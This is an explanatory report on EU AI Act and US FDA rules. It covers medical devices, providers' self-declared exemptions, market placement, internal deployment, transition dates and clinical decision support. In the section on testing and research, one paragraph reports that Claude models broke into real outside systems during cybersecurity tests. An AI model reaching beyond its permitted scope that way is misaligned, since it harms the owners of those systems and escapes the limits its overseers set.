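The European Parliament first tried to make this move through the AI Omnibus. Its amendments of 26 March 2026 would have shifted all the laws in Section A to Section B, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*. A first round of negotiations with the Council failed on 28 April. In the deal that followed in early May, the Council's preference for parallel rules prevailed, according to the industry association MedTech Europe, and medical devices stayed in Section A. The argument has continued in the revision of the device regulations, as the law firm Taylor Wessing expected.

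MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues for the move using the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The MDR already requires the manufacturer to show that the software works clinically, monitor it after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. MedTech Europe argues that a separate conformity pathway for the AI would repeat this work without adding a meaningful safety check, because the danger to the patient is inseparable from the device. Bitkom also supports the move as a way to avoid a double burden.

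The association overstates how separate the AI Act's procedure is. MDCG explains that the AI requirements form part of the device's own conformity assessment, and that manufacturers can keep a single set of technical documentation. The AI Act does create extra work, but much of it does not repeat what the device regulations require, which MDCG notes do not explicitly address risks specific to AI. The Act adds automatic logs, a search for bias in the data, a check that the system does not infringe fundamental rights, and a duty on deployers to monitor the system in use.

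Opponents worry about what would replace these duties. In March, Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines, argued in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that the Parliament's version of the move would let devices keep the high-risk label without meaningful obligations, and that copying AI requirements into the device regulations would not close the gap. On 15 July, a coalition representing consumers, doctors, pharmacists, hospitals and others asked the Commission to keep devices under the AI Act, in BEUC's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026). The hospitals supported this even though, as deployers, they would have duties of their own under the Act.

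Germany's association of testing organisations, the TÜV-Verband, also opposes the exemption and warns that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members include notified bodies, which earn money from such checks, so like the manufacturers it has a commercial interest. Hogan Lovells takes a middle position. It calls the proposal a disruptive shift that would leave very few AI Act provisions in force for devices, but does not regard it as deregulation, since the device regulations would still apply.

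Emergency triage software can be both a medical device and a use listed in Annex III. MDCG currently resolves this overlap by letting the product route prevail. Bitkom fears that after a move to Section B, Annex III could still make some devices high-risk, and asks legislators to rule this out. If they do not, triage software could remain subject to the AI Act's duties while a more dangerous program for another purpose became exempt, which the move's supporters do not want.

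The Parliament's public health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. Its text largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband's complaint about AI Act exemptions, issued the same day, suggests the committee kept the move to Section B in some form. In *MDR-Reform*, Pharma Deutschland welcomes the committee's text and says the reform could save €3.3 billion a year.

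The full Parliament has yet to vote, and it must then agree on a text with the Council. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that a vote would take place in December, though this may be the committee vote. If the revision takes effect before the AI Act's duties for products begin in August 2028, most of those duties may never apply directly to medical devices.

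### One program under three sets of rules

A program might examine a photograph of a rash and tell a family doctor whether the rash is eczema or a fungal infection. A mistake is unlikely to cause serious harm, but the steroid creams that doctors prescribe for eczema can make a fungal infection worse.

| Rules | Device class | Does a notified body take part? | AI Act high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
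| Today's Rule 11 | IIa | Yes | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| New Rule 11, if the program stays in class IIa | IIa | Yes | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| New Rule 11, if the program drops to class I | I | No | No |
| Today's Rule 11 and a move to Section B | IIa | Yes | Only those that a Commission act applies |

Today the program is in class IIa because the doctor uses its answer to make a diagnosis. From August 2028, its manufacturer would have to build in automatic logs and check the training images for bias, such as too few images of dark skin. The doctor's practice would have to monitor the program and report problems.

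If the new Rule 11 puts the program in class I, the manufacturer can sell it without outside review, and the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply. Device law would still require clinical data that represent the intended patients, but nobody outside the company would check the data before the sale. This may be reasonable for a program that can do so little harm. The AI Act is arguably too broad in currently treating it as high-risk, and a rule closer to clinical risk would correct that.

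After a move to Section B, the notified body would still assess the program as a device and could question the clinical data, but the specific duties to search for bias and keep logs would lapse unless the Commission restored them. The move would not depend on how much harm a program can do, so the same would be true of a class III program that detects strokes.

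## EU self-assessment: the provider declares its system not high-risk

EU product law does not require anyone outside the company to review software that ranks job applicants. The software is still high-risk under Article 6(2) of the AI Act, because Annex III lists this use as sensitive, unless the provider decides that the software's role in decisions is too small to put anyone at significant risk. The provider makes this decision before the system goes on the market, and no authority has to approve it.

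### The list of sensitive uses

Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. A system used in one of these areas is high-risk only if its purpose matches a specific use on the list. The Commission can add or remove uses under certain conditions.

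The list of high-risk uses includes recruiting and selecting people for jobs. According to examples published by the European Commission, software that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording is outside the list because it does not select anybody. A program that helps a jobseeker tailor her CV is also outside the list because she controls it, rather than the employer.

Small differences in purpose can decide whether a system is high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, rating the creditworthiness of individuals is a listed use, but rating only companies is not. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering is acting for itself and not for the police, so its software is not a law enforcement system.

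A provider cannot take a system off the high-risk list by adding a human reviewer. The Commission reasons that human involvement does not change the system's purpose, and the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. New York City's law on hiring tools gives human discretion much more weight.

### Four conditions for an exemption

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It sets out four conditions, and a system needs to meet only one. The examples in the table come from the Commission's draft and from recital 53 of the Act.

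| Condition | A system that could qualify | A change that would end the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| (a) It performs a narrow procedural task | Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for | It scores the applications |
| (b) It improves the result of a completed human activity | A checker that flags contradictions in a finished decision | It proposes a substantially different decision |
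| (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Software that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading | It replaces a grade without proper human review |
| (d) It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | A tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | It recommends an outcome for the case |

Condition (c) allows the software the most influence. A person may reconsider a finished decision because the software flagged it as unusual, as long as that person reviews the case properly.

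Article 6(3) begins with the risk of harm, but the Commission treats the four conditions as the whole test. A provider need not separately assess how dangerous its system is, and a system that meets one condition may be exempt even though "certain risks might remain". The exemption is therefore procedural, because it depends mainly on the system's role in a decision process. The Commission tries to limit the remaining risks by reading the conditions narrowly and in light of the phrase about materially influencing decisions.

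A system that can harm people could still fall outside the high-risk rules. The Commission suggests that a program could qualify under condition (a) if it flags incomplete visa forms so that the authority can return them. If the program wrongly flagged a complete form, the applicant might miss a deadline.

### Systems that profile people

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Predicting who will do a job well is profiling, but sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

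Providers have less freedom under the profiling rule than under the conditions, because the rule applies where a system "performs" profiling, while each condition refers to what the system "is intended to" do. Under that wording, a provider's statement of purpose should not matter if the software actually evaluates people. The Commission weakens this distinction in its draft by telling providers to ask whether they intend the system to evaluate personal aspects.

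The profiling rule may also apply to systems that legislators wanted to exempt. The Commission describes a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The tool could meet condition (c), but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. By the same reasoning, software that examines one teacher's grading might profile the teacher, even though recital 53 uses it to illustrate the exemption. The Commission's example of an exempt hiring audit avoids this problem because the data is anonymised.

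### A declaration that nobody has to approve

A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before it places the system on the market or puts it into service. According to the draft guidelines, the document should describe the system's purpose, identify the Annex III use and the condition that applies, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. The provider keeps the document and hands it over if an authority asks. It must also register the system in an EU database.

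The exemption mainly benefits the provider by sparing it the work of complying with the duties for high-risk systems. It also frees the employers, schools and banks that use the system from such duties. It usually doesn't affect outside review, because the Act lets providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance. Of the Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need a notified body.

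Systems listed in Annex III are high-risk by default, but in practice the provider's declaration determines whether the high-risk duties apply until an authority intervenes. A medical device manufacturer has less freedom, because a notified body that reviews its software can dispute the class the manufacturer chose.

In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024), the Oxford legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues that lobbying weakened the Act and left it too dependent on self-certification, with weak oversight and far-reaching exceptions. Article 6(3) fits her criticism well, because the firm that would pay to comply with the high-risk rules also decides whether its system is high-risk. Words such as "narrow" and "preparatory" are vague enough that a firm can settle doubts in its own favour without lying.

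The main reply is that authorities can correct the declaration later. They learn of the system through its registration and can then request the assessment. Under Article 80, they can evaluate the system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to circumvent those rules. A provider that made an honest mistake would first have a chance to correct it.

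This reply has some force, but an authority has to notice the error first, and complaints may not help much. The Act requires employers to tell job applicants when they use a high-risk system to help make hiring decisions, but not when they use an exempt one. If a misclassified tool ranks an applicant last, she may therefore never learn that the tool exists. Even if an authority later corrects the classification, she will not get the interview she missed.

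### The dispute over registration

In November 2025 the Commission proposed, as part of the AI Omnibus, to abolish registration for exempted systems. Providers would still have had to document their assessments. The Commission estimated that the change would save at most 1,485 companies €100 each, or €148,500 a year in total.

In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected to abolishing registration. They called the savings negligible and warned that abolition would encourage providers to claim the exemption "without critical analysis". They also argued that registration helps buyers check a system before they use it. Citing a 2025 study by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, they noted that interpretations of the rules differ and that systems could be assessed incorrectly.

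The Parliament and the Council kept the duty to register, a reversal that the law firm Paul, Weiss links to this objection. Recital 22 of the AI Omnibus, in the official text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But the Omnibus also shortened the entry. It deleted the short summary of the provider's reasons for considering the system not high-risk (Annex VIII, Section B, point 7) and the list of member states where the system was available (point 9).

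The remaining entry identifies the provider and the system, describes the system's intended purpose, names the condition the provider relies on and states whether the system is still on the market. Someone looking up a recruitment tool can learn that its provider claims condition (a), but not why the provider thinks the task is narrow or whether the tool is available in their country. Only authorities can request the full assessment. For systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, the entry is in a non-public part of the database.

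This is a weaker safeguard than the one the data protection authorities defended. The first benefit they named was that registration tells the public the provider's grounds for declaring its system not high-risk, which were in point 7. The shorter entry can still alert an authority to a doubtful system, but journalists and researchers now have much less to examine. This could also affect future rules, because the Commission must delete any of the four conditions if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that deletion is necessary to maintain protection.

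There is little good data on how firms classify their own systems, partly because the duties for Annex III systems have not begun yet. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI assessed 106 business AI systems under the Commission's original proposal for the Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%. The study predates the final version of Article 6(3), so it cannot show how often firms will use the exemption. But the large unclear group suggests that providers will have to decide many doubtful cases themselves.

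### General-purpose systems and agents

The provider also influences the classification earlier, when it describes the system's purpose. A company that sells a general chatbot might state in its terms of service that customers must not use it for hiring. Under the European Commission's draft, such a clause is insufficient if the company's examples or sales material promote high-risk uses. If a company presents its chatbot as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the intended purpose under the draft, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

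The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and thinks it may be a demanding standard. The firm notes that many providers mention recruitment or public-sector decisions in their marketing.

A court might not accept the presumption in full. Intended purpose depends on what the provider specifies, and the Act treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as a separate concept. A company that never mentions hiring has arguably not specified it as a purpose, even if a customer could easily use the chatbot to compare applicants. The Commission's position is stronger against a company that advertises its chatbot for every business task, because those tasks include hiring.

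If the Commission's view holds, a company could no longer avoid high-risk status just by presenting a product for schools as general-purpose, a move that Yew and colleagues describe. It could still avoid that status by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all its materials. An employer that then used the chatbot to rank applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. Under the AI Omnibus, the chatbot's maker would not have to give the employer technical documentation if the maker had clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

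The Commission also wants providers to judge connected components together. Suppose a recruitment agent has one component that extracts facts from CVs, another that compares those facts with the job description and a third that sends invitations. In the Commission's view, the agent is a single high-risk system if the components together materially influence who gets an interview, even if the provider claims that extracting facts and sending invitations are narrow procedural tasks. A component can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the decision.

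This prevents a provider from splitting a high-risk system into exempt pieces. It is harder to apply to a general agent that plans its own steps, because its steps may form a hiring process only after a customer asks for one.

### From formatting CVs to ranking them

A company might sell software that extracts education and work experience from CVs, puts them into a standard format and stores them in a database that recruiters can search. The Commission treats such a system as exempt in its employment examples. It describes the task as narrow and procedural, which is condition (a), but cites condition (d). The company documents its assessment and registers the software, but has none of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

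A year later it adds a score for how well each applicant fits the job and lists the highest scores first. The Commission classifies such a ranking tool as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because they use its scores as a primary input. The software probably also profiles applicants, since it evaluates each one's suitability, and if so, none of the four conditions can exempt it from the high-risk classification. The CVs and recruiters are the same as before, but the recruiters may now never read the CV of an applicant near the bottom of a long list.

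Cases between these examples are harder to classify. In another of the Commission's examples, software searches CV databases and social media for people who match a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist. The Commission considers this tool high-risk. But a recruiter who searches the formatted database for applicants with five years' experience also gets a list of matching people. In these examples, the Commission does not explain when a list of search results becomes a shortlist.

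A company whose recruitment software is close to the high-risk line has a good reason to call it a database. Its public entry would repeat that description without explaining how the search orders its results. To find out, an authority would have to request the company's assessment or test the software. The authority could also read the company's advertising, since a promise to put the best candidates at the top of the list would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the software only formats CVs.

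## EU market placement: what counts as released, and when

The duties for software that ranks job applicants begin only when its provider releases it. The AI Act has different tests of release for systems and models. A provider releases an AI system by placing it on the market or putting it into service, so the bank in the first section released its credit-scoring software even though only its own loan officers use it. For general-purpose models, Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market, according to the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*.

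That leaves it unclear whether the Act covers a general-purpose model that a company trains and lets only its own staff use. This matters because the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to models, while few duties apply to an in-house system that is not high-risk.

### Interfaces, partners and exports

A developer can place a model on the market without giving anyone a copy. Recital 97 of the Act mentions downloads, physical copies and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add chatbots on websites, mobile apps, cloud services and copies installed on a customer's own computers. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

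In the Commission's view, a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model to another company in the EU that builds on it. There is no minimum number of customers, so a release to a few selected partners counts, even if they pay nothing, as long as the supply is part of a commercial activity. It is less clear whether giving a model to outside testers counts. A firm that only tests the model for dangerous abilities on the developer's behalf is arguably part of the developer's own testing, which the Act exempts before release. A firm that also used the model for its ordinary work would look more like a customer.

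A developer may try to keep its model out of the EU, but other companies can still bring it in. Suppose a Californian developer licenses a model to a Korean company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in the EU. The European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market once the app is, and treats the developer as the model's provider. The developer can avoid this role by clearly and unequivocally excluding use of the model in the EU, including in products meant for sale there. If the Korean company sells the app in the EU anyway, it becomes the model's provider instead. It would then have to publish a summary of the training content, which could be difficult because it took no part in the training.

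Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if someone in the EU uses the output of their AI system. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act could therefore cover a research system that a foreign developer runs abroad if the developer shares the results with its European staff. But such a system is unlikely to be high-risk, so few duties would follow. Article 2(1)(c) also does not mention models, so a developer that sends only outputs to Europe has a reasonable argument that the rules for models do not apply to it.

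### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use their models before the public can, and might never release some of them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 was available inside the company for six months before its release. Staff can use unreleased models for legal or personnel work, or to help build the next model. Californian law expressly covers some internal use, but the AI Act does not expressly mention it.

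One way to bring such models under the Act is to read "placing on the market" broadly. Placement requires supply in the course of a commercial activity, which the Blue Guide interprets as a business-related context. A developer that gives its European staff access to a model might qualify. Pistillo doubts this reading because it would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. Those doubts seem justified, since the legislators used both terms for systems but only "placing on the market" for models.

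His other argument is stronger. Employees usually use a model through a coding assistant or an agent that can open files and run programs, and that tool is an AI system. If the developer supplies the tool to its staff in the EU, it puts the system into service. Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should also be considered placed on the market. On this view, the only in-house models outside the Act would be those that staff use without any surrounding system.

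The recital also contains an exception, however, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. In the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the duties for models do not cover "purely internal processes" if the company could supply its products and services to others without them and they do not affect people's rights. The recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), combines these sentences, so the exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

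This reading has sensible results. A small model that sorts a company's internal email stays outside the rules. The same model is probably covered if the company needs it to run a public chatbot, because that use is essential to a service for others. A developer's most powerful model is covered even if staff use it only for research, provided they use it in the EU through a system the developer has put into service.

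But the argument depends heavily on a recital, which can help a court interpret the articles but cannot override them. A developer could reply that Article 2(1) requires market placement, and that "always" only denies exemptions to models that have already reached the market. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines do not settle the matter. Their examples include internal processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the EU, but not every internal use of a model with systemic risk. Pistillo calls the question open, and it will probably remain so until the Court of Justice rules on it.

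Developers could also avoid the rules by limiting where a model is used. Putting a system into service for one's own use means use in the EU, so a developer could give an unreleased model to its staff in San Francisco but not to its office in Dublin. The argument from recital 97 would then lose its first step, even though the model would be just as capable and as easy to steal.

### Testing and research

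Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model is on the market or in service. A developer that spends months training and testing a model for release might therefore expect no duties until release.

For models with systemic risk, however, the European Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives the model its general abilities. It expects the provider to assess risks continuously from then on. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold for systemic risk, and it may learn this before training starts. In its guidance on the transition, the Commission addresses this duty to companies that train a model "with a view to placing" it on the market.

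This is hard to reconcile with the definition of a provider, since a company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market. The Commission had promised to clarify which duties apply during development, but Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) finds no significant explanation in the final guidelines. It is also unclear what happens if a developer assesses a model's risks for a planned release but then keeps the model for itself.

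An AI model can cause harm before it is released. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Developers run such tests before release, when rules that depend on sale or customer use do not yet apply. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check compliance. A test that reaches outside systems by mistake does not fit that definition well. The Commission's view of a model's life would bring more of these incidents under the Act, because providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. Without that view, the victims would have to rely on other laws, such as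 those against computer intrusion.

Article 2(6) separately exempts systems and models, but only if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which somebody built them and put them into service. The exemption continues after the system or model comes into use. A general-purpose model that also drafts contracts does not qualify. Recital 25 distinguishes such work from product-oriented research, which is exempt only until the system or model goes into service or on the market.

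The difficult case is AI that helps a company develop better AI. Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which also separates scientific research from product development. REACH limits the scientific category to work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, he suggests that scientific research would include training a small model with a deliberate fault to study that fault, while finding ways to make a company's chips train its models faster would count as product development.

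He acknowledges problems with the analogy. Some plainly scientific projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and EU data protection law counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a company may publish a new training method as science and use it in its next commercial model. The word "sole" should exclude most in-house models at commercial developers, since those models serve several purposes. But outsiders can't easily see how a company uses a model it hasn't released, so an authority may have to start with the company's own description.

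### Open-source releases

A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has placed it on the market, but may have fewer duties. Article 2(12) exempts open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency duties, according to the text reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX. The exemption for open-source models is narrower. Their developers do not have to write technical documentation for authorities or for companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if they are based elsewhere. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk.

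The European Commission interprets the exemption to cover a model only if its parameters and information on its architecture and use are public, and everyone is free to use, change and redistribute it. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires extra permission once a product has more than a certain number of users. A developer also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and shows paid advertisements there. It may sell optional support, and it may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety if the restriction is proportionate.

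The legislators reasoned that open models help research and innovation, and that publishing them already provides much of the information the documents would contain. The second reason justifies less paperwork, but a published model can be as dangerous as an unpublished one, and its developer cannot recall the copies. It therefore makes sense to keep the full duties for models with systemic risk.

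### Older systems and models

The duties that apply to a system also depend on when its provider first released it. The AI Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules and rewrote Article 111(2), which deals with systems already on the market or in service when the rules begin. The table shows the main dates.

| Type of AI | Released before | Effect on the older system or model |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
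| High-risk systems in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The date for its group above | Must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that must mark synthetic content | 2 August 2026 | Had to comply by 2 December 2026 |

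The Act's exemption for older high-risk systems covers all their "operators", a term that includes both providers and deployers, so an employer that uses an exempt hiring tool has no high-risk duties. The Act's prohibitions still apply to older systems.

Under recital 39 of the European Union's AI Omnibus, a provider that lawfully released at least one unit of a system before the cutoff date can keep selling the same type and model without new duties or certification. Outside the public sector, the exemption has no end date, so a company could still be selling the system to new customers in 2035.

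The exemption ends when the design changes significantly, but it is unclear which changes are significant. Recital 39 refers to a design that "remains unchanged", while the article allows minor changes. Recital 177 of the AI Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. That comparison is hard to apply to many older systems because it depends on what the provider planned for in its original conformity assessment, and they never had one. Hosted software also has no obvious units, so if a company runs one copy for all its customers and updates it every week, an authority would have to decide when the updates add up to a new design.

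Older general-purpose models have until August 2027 to comply, and a redesign does not bring that deadline forward. The European Commission treats later development by the same company as part of the same model's life, although a new large pre-training run would normally produce a new model. A version that a developer fine-tuned in 2026 from its own July 2025 model therefore seems to have the same deadline. Developers of older models do not have to retrain them where that is impossible or where information about the training data is missing, but they must disclose and justify any such gaps. The Commission has been able to fine providers of newer models since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

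### Two identical hiring systems

Suppose two companies write identical software that ranks job applicants. Company A first sells its version on 1 December 2027, and company B on 3 December.

| Event | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| First sale to a private employer | No high-risk duties | All high-risk duties |
| Sale of the same version to another private employer in 2031 | No high-risk duties | All high-risk duties |
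| Significant redesign in 2031 | High-risk duties begin | Company B must assess the system again |
| Version intended for public job centres | Must comply by 2 August 2030 | Must comply from the first sale |

Company B must check its training data for bias before the first sale, while company A can sell the same program without checking. In 2031, an employer using B's version must tell applicants about it, but the AI Act does not require this of an employer using A's. Discrimination and data protection laws cover both groups of applicants.

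Company A has avoided the cost of compliance by selling two days earlier. Any company with a nearly finished product in late 2027 will have a similar reason to hurry. But if it sells an unfinished version, it will soon want to change it, and a significant change ends the exemption. Selling early would work better for gas boiler control software, which the manufacturer may not change for years, than for a hiring tool that depends on fast-changing models.

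An early launch is not necessarily avoision, since the legislators chose to exempt products already on the market. A token sale to a friendly customer on the last day before the cutoff would be closer to avoision. The sale would satisfy the wording of recital 39, but the company would hardly have relied on the old rules in the way the exemption is meant to protect.

The incentive to avoid redesign may do more harm. Suppose company A discovers that its software ranks women too low. Fixing this properly might require new training data and a new scoring method, which could count as a significant change and trigger all the high-risk duties. Under the AI Act alone, it would be cheaper to leave the fault in place, although discrimination law gives the company and its customers a reason to fix it.

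The AI Omnibus also lets more systems qualify for the exemption. It delays the duties for Annex III systems, originally due on 2 August 2026, which gives companies another 16 months to release systems before the duties begin. A private-sector system released by then will never have to meet them unless it changes significantly.

### The case for transition rules

Without a transition period, an employer that had lawfully bought a hiring tool might have to stop using it immediately because the supplier had not finished its paperwork. Suppliers would also need to assess all their products at the same time. The European Union delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and applying the rules to every existing system on the first day would have made those problems worse.

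These are good reasons to give existing systems time, but they do not justify an exemption with no end date. An employer that buys company A's software in 2031 has not relied on the law as it stood in 2027, and by then company A will have had more than three years to prepare. Legislators could let existing customers keep their copies for longer while requiring new sales to comply from a fixed date. They have already set fixed deadlines for public authorities and for older general-purpose models. A deadline for private-sector systems would also give companies less reason to leave a faulty design unchanged.

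## US medical software: the stated use and the intended reader

An American company that writes software for doctors has to work out whether its product is legally a medical device, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies its device rules only if it is. The company may then need the FDA's permission before selling the product, and companies often get that permission by comparing their product with an older device.

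Whether a product is a medical device depends mainly on its intended use. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) quotes a definition under which a device is an article intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. The same pulse sensor can therefore be a device when its maker sells it to detect heart disease and an ordinary gadget when sold to joggers.

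Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), lists five kinds of software that the act excludes. Four of them cover hospital administration, healthy lifestyles, patient records, and the storage or display of data. The fifth is clinical decision support, which helps health professionals decide how to care for a patient. AI that advises doctors can qualify for this exclusion.

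### The four criteria for decision support

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes decision support software only if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reproduces:

1. The software is not meant to collect or analyse medical images, signals from in vitro diagnostics, or signals and patterns from equipment that takes measurements of the body, such as a heart monitor.
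2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

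Whether software counts as a device depends a good deal on the type of data it analyses. The FDA treats a single glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Software that analyses the stream is therefore a device. The agency acknowledges a continuum between the two. It would exclude from the device definition a program that suggests follow-up for a lung patient based on his average daily step count, but not one that searches hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs that a patient is getting worse.

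None of the criteria mentions how serious the disease is. In one of FDA's examples, software that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient based on published studies is excluded as long as the doctor can see the studies. Software that listens to a cough to diagnose a sinus infection is a device, because sound is a signal. A bad choice of chemotherapy could do far more harm than a missed sinus infection.

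The statute also limits the exclusion based on hazard. The exclusion does not cover software that meets the legal test for the highest-risk class of devices. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can also withdraw the exclusion from a software function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But the Secretary must first give notice, allow time for comments and issue a final order, and the software can stay on sale in the meantime.

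### One list, two readers

Suppose a program reads a patient's asthma diagnosis and age from her medical record and lists the approved drugs for her condition. The software is not a device if the company intends the list for doctors and shows them where it comes from. Offering the same list to the patient makes the software a device, because the exclusion covers only recommendations to health care professionals. FDA includes in that group anyone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care, such as a nurse or pharmacist, but not a parent who looks after an asthmatic child.

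The distinction makes sense because a doctor is more likely than a patient to notice that a drug on the list is wrong for this patient. But the intended reader is a procedural fact and only a rough proxy for hazard. A list of cholesterol drugs may be harmless to a patient who needs a prescription to get any of them, while a doctor can act on a bad list immediately.

The FDA sometimes announces that it does not intend to enforce the device rules for certain products, even though they are devices. This is called enforcement discretion. According to Arnold & Porter (2022), the agency dropped one such policy, which covered decision support for patients and caregivers, when it issued its final guidance in 2022. The 2026 guidance refers developers of patient software to the FDA's other digital health policies. Under some of these, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for low-risk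 products.

### Artificial choices

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted "recommendations" to mean more than one option. Software that gave doctors a single answer was therefore a device, while software that listed several options could be excluded from that definition. *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) reports criticism that this forced developers to add artificial options even where clinical guidelines clearly favoured one.

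For example, a program might calculate that one antibiotic suits a patient best. To stay outside device law, its developer could list two poorer drugs below it. The calculation would be the same, but the product would be less useful, and a hurried doctor might pick one of the poorer drugs by mistake. This would be avoision if the developer added the drugs only to escape review. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, mention reports that some developers designed their tools to avoid triggering the rules.

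Senator Bill Cassidy, who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had imposed limits not in the statute. Barbara Evans petitioned the agency on constitutional grounds. According to the insurer Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance*, she argued that the guidance restricts the information that reaches doctors and therefore what they can tell patients.

### The guidance of January 2026

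The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a minor correction on 29 January. The agency still considers that software with a single specific output fails the criterion on recommendations. But it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. The table shows some of the FDA's examples, all for use by health professionals.

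| Software | FDA's position | A change that would bring back enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Device, rules not enforced | It also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Predicts future heart and circulation problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Device, rules not enforced | It predicts a problem in the next 24 hours |
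| Sends patients with chronic back pain to a surgeon or to milder treatment | Device, rules not enforced | It does this for acute pain after an injury |
| Lists approved drugs for a patient's asthma | Not a device | It gives the list to the patient |

Danzis and Dworkin note that the FDA does not explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. The FDA's examples are also less strict than its wording. Several antibiotics are often reasonable for a patient's symptoms and history, yet the FDA accepts software that names one. If a company may present one of several good options as the only appropriate one, the condition will not restrict much.

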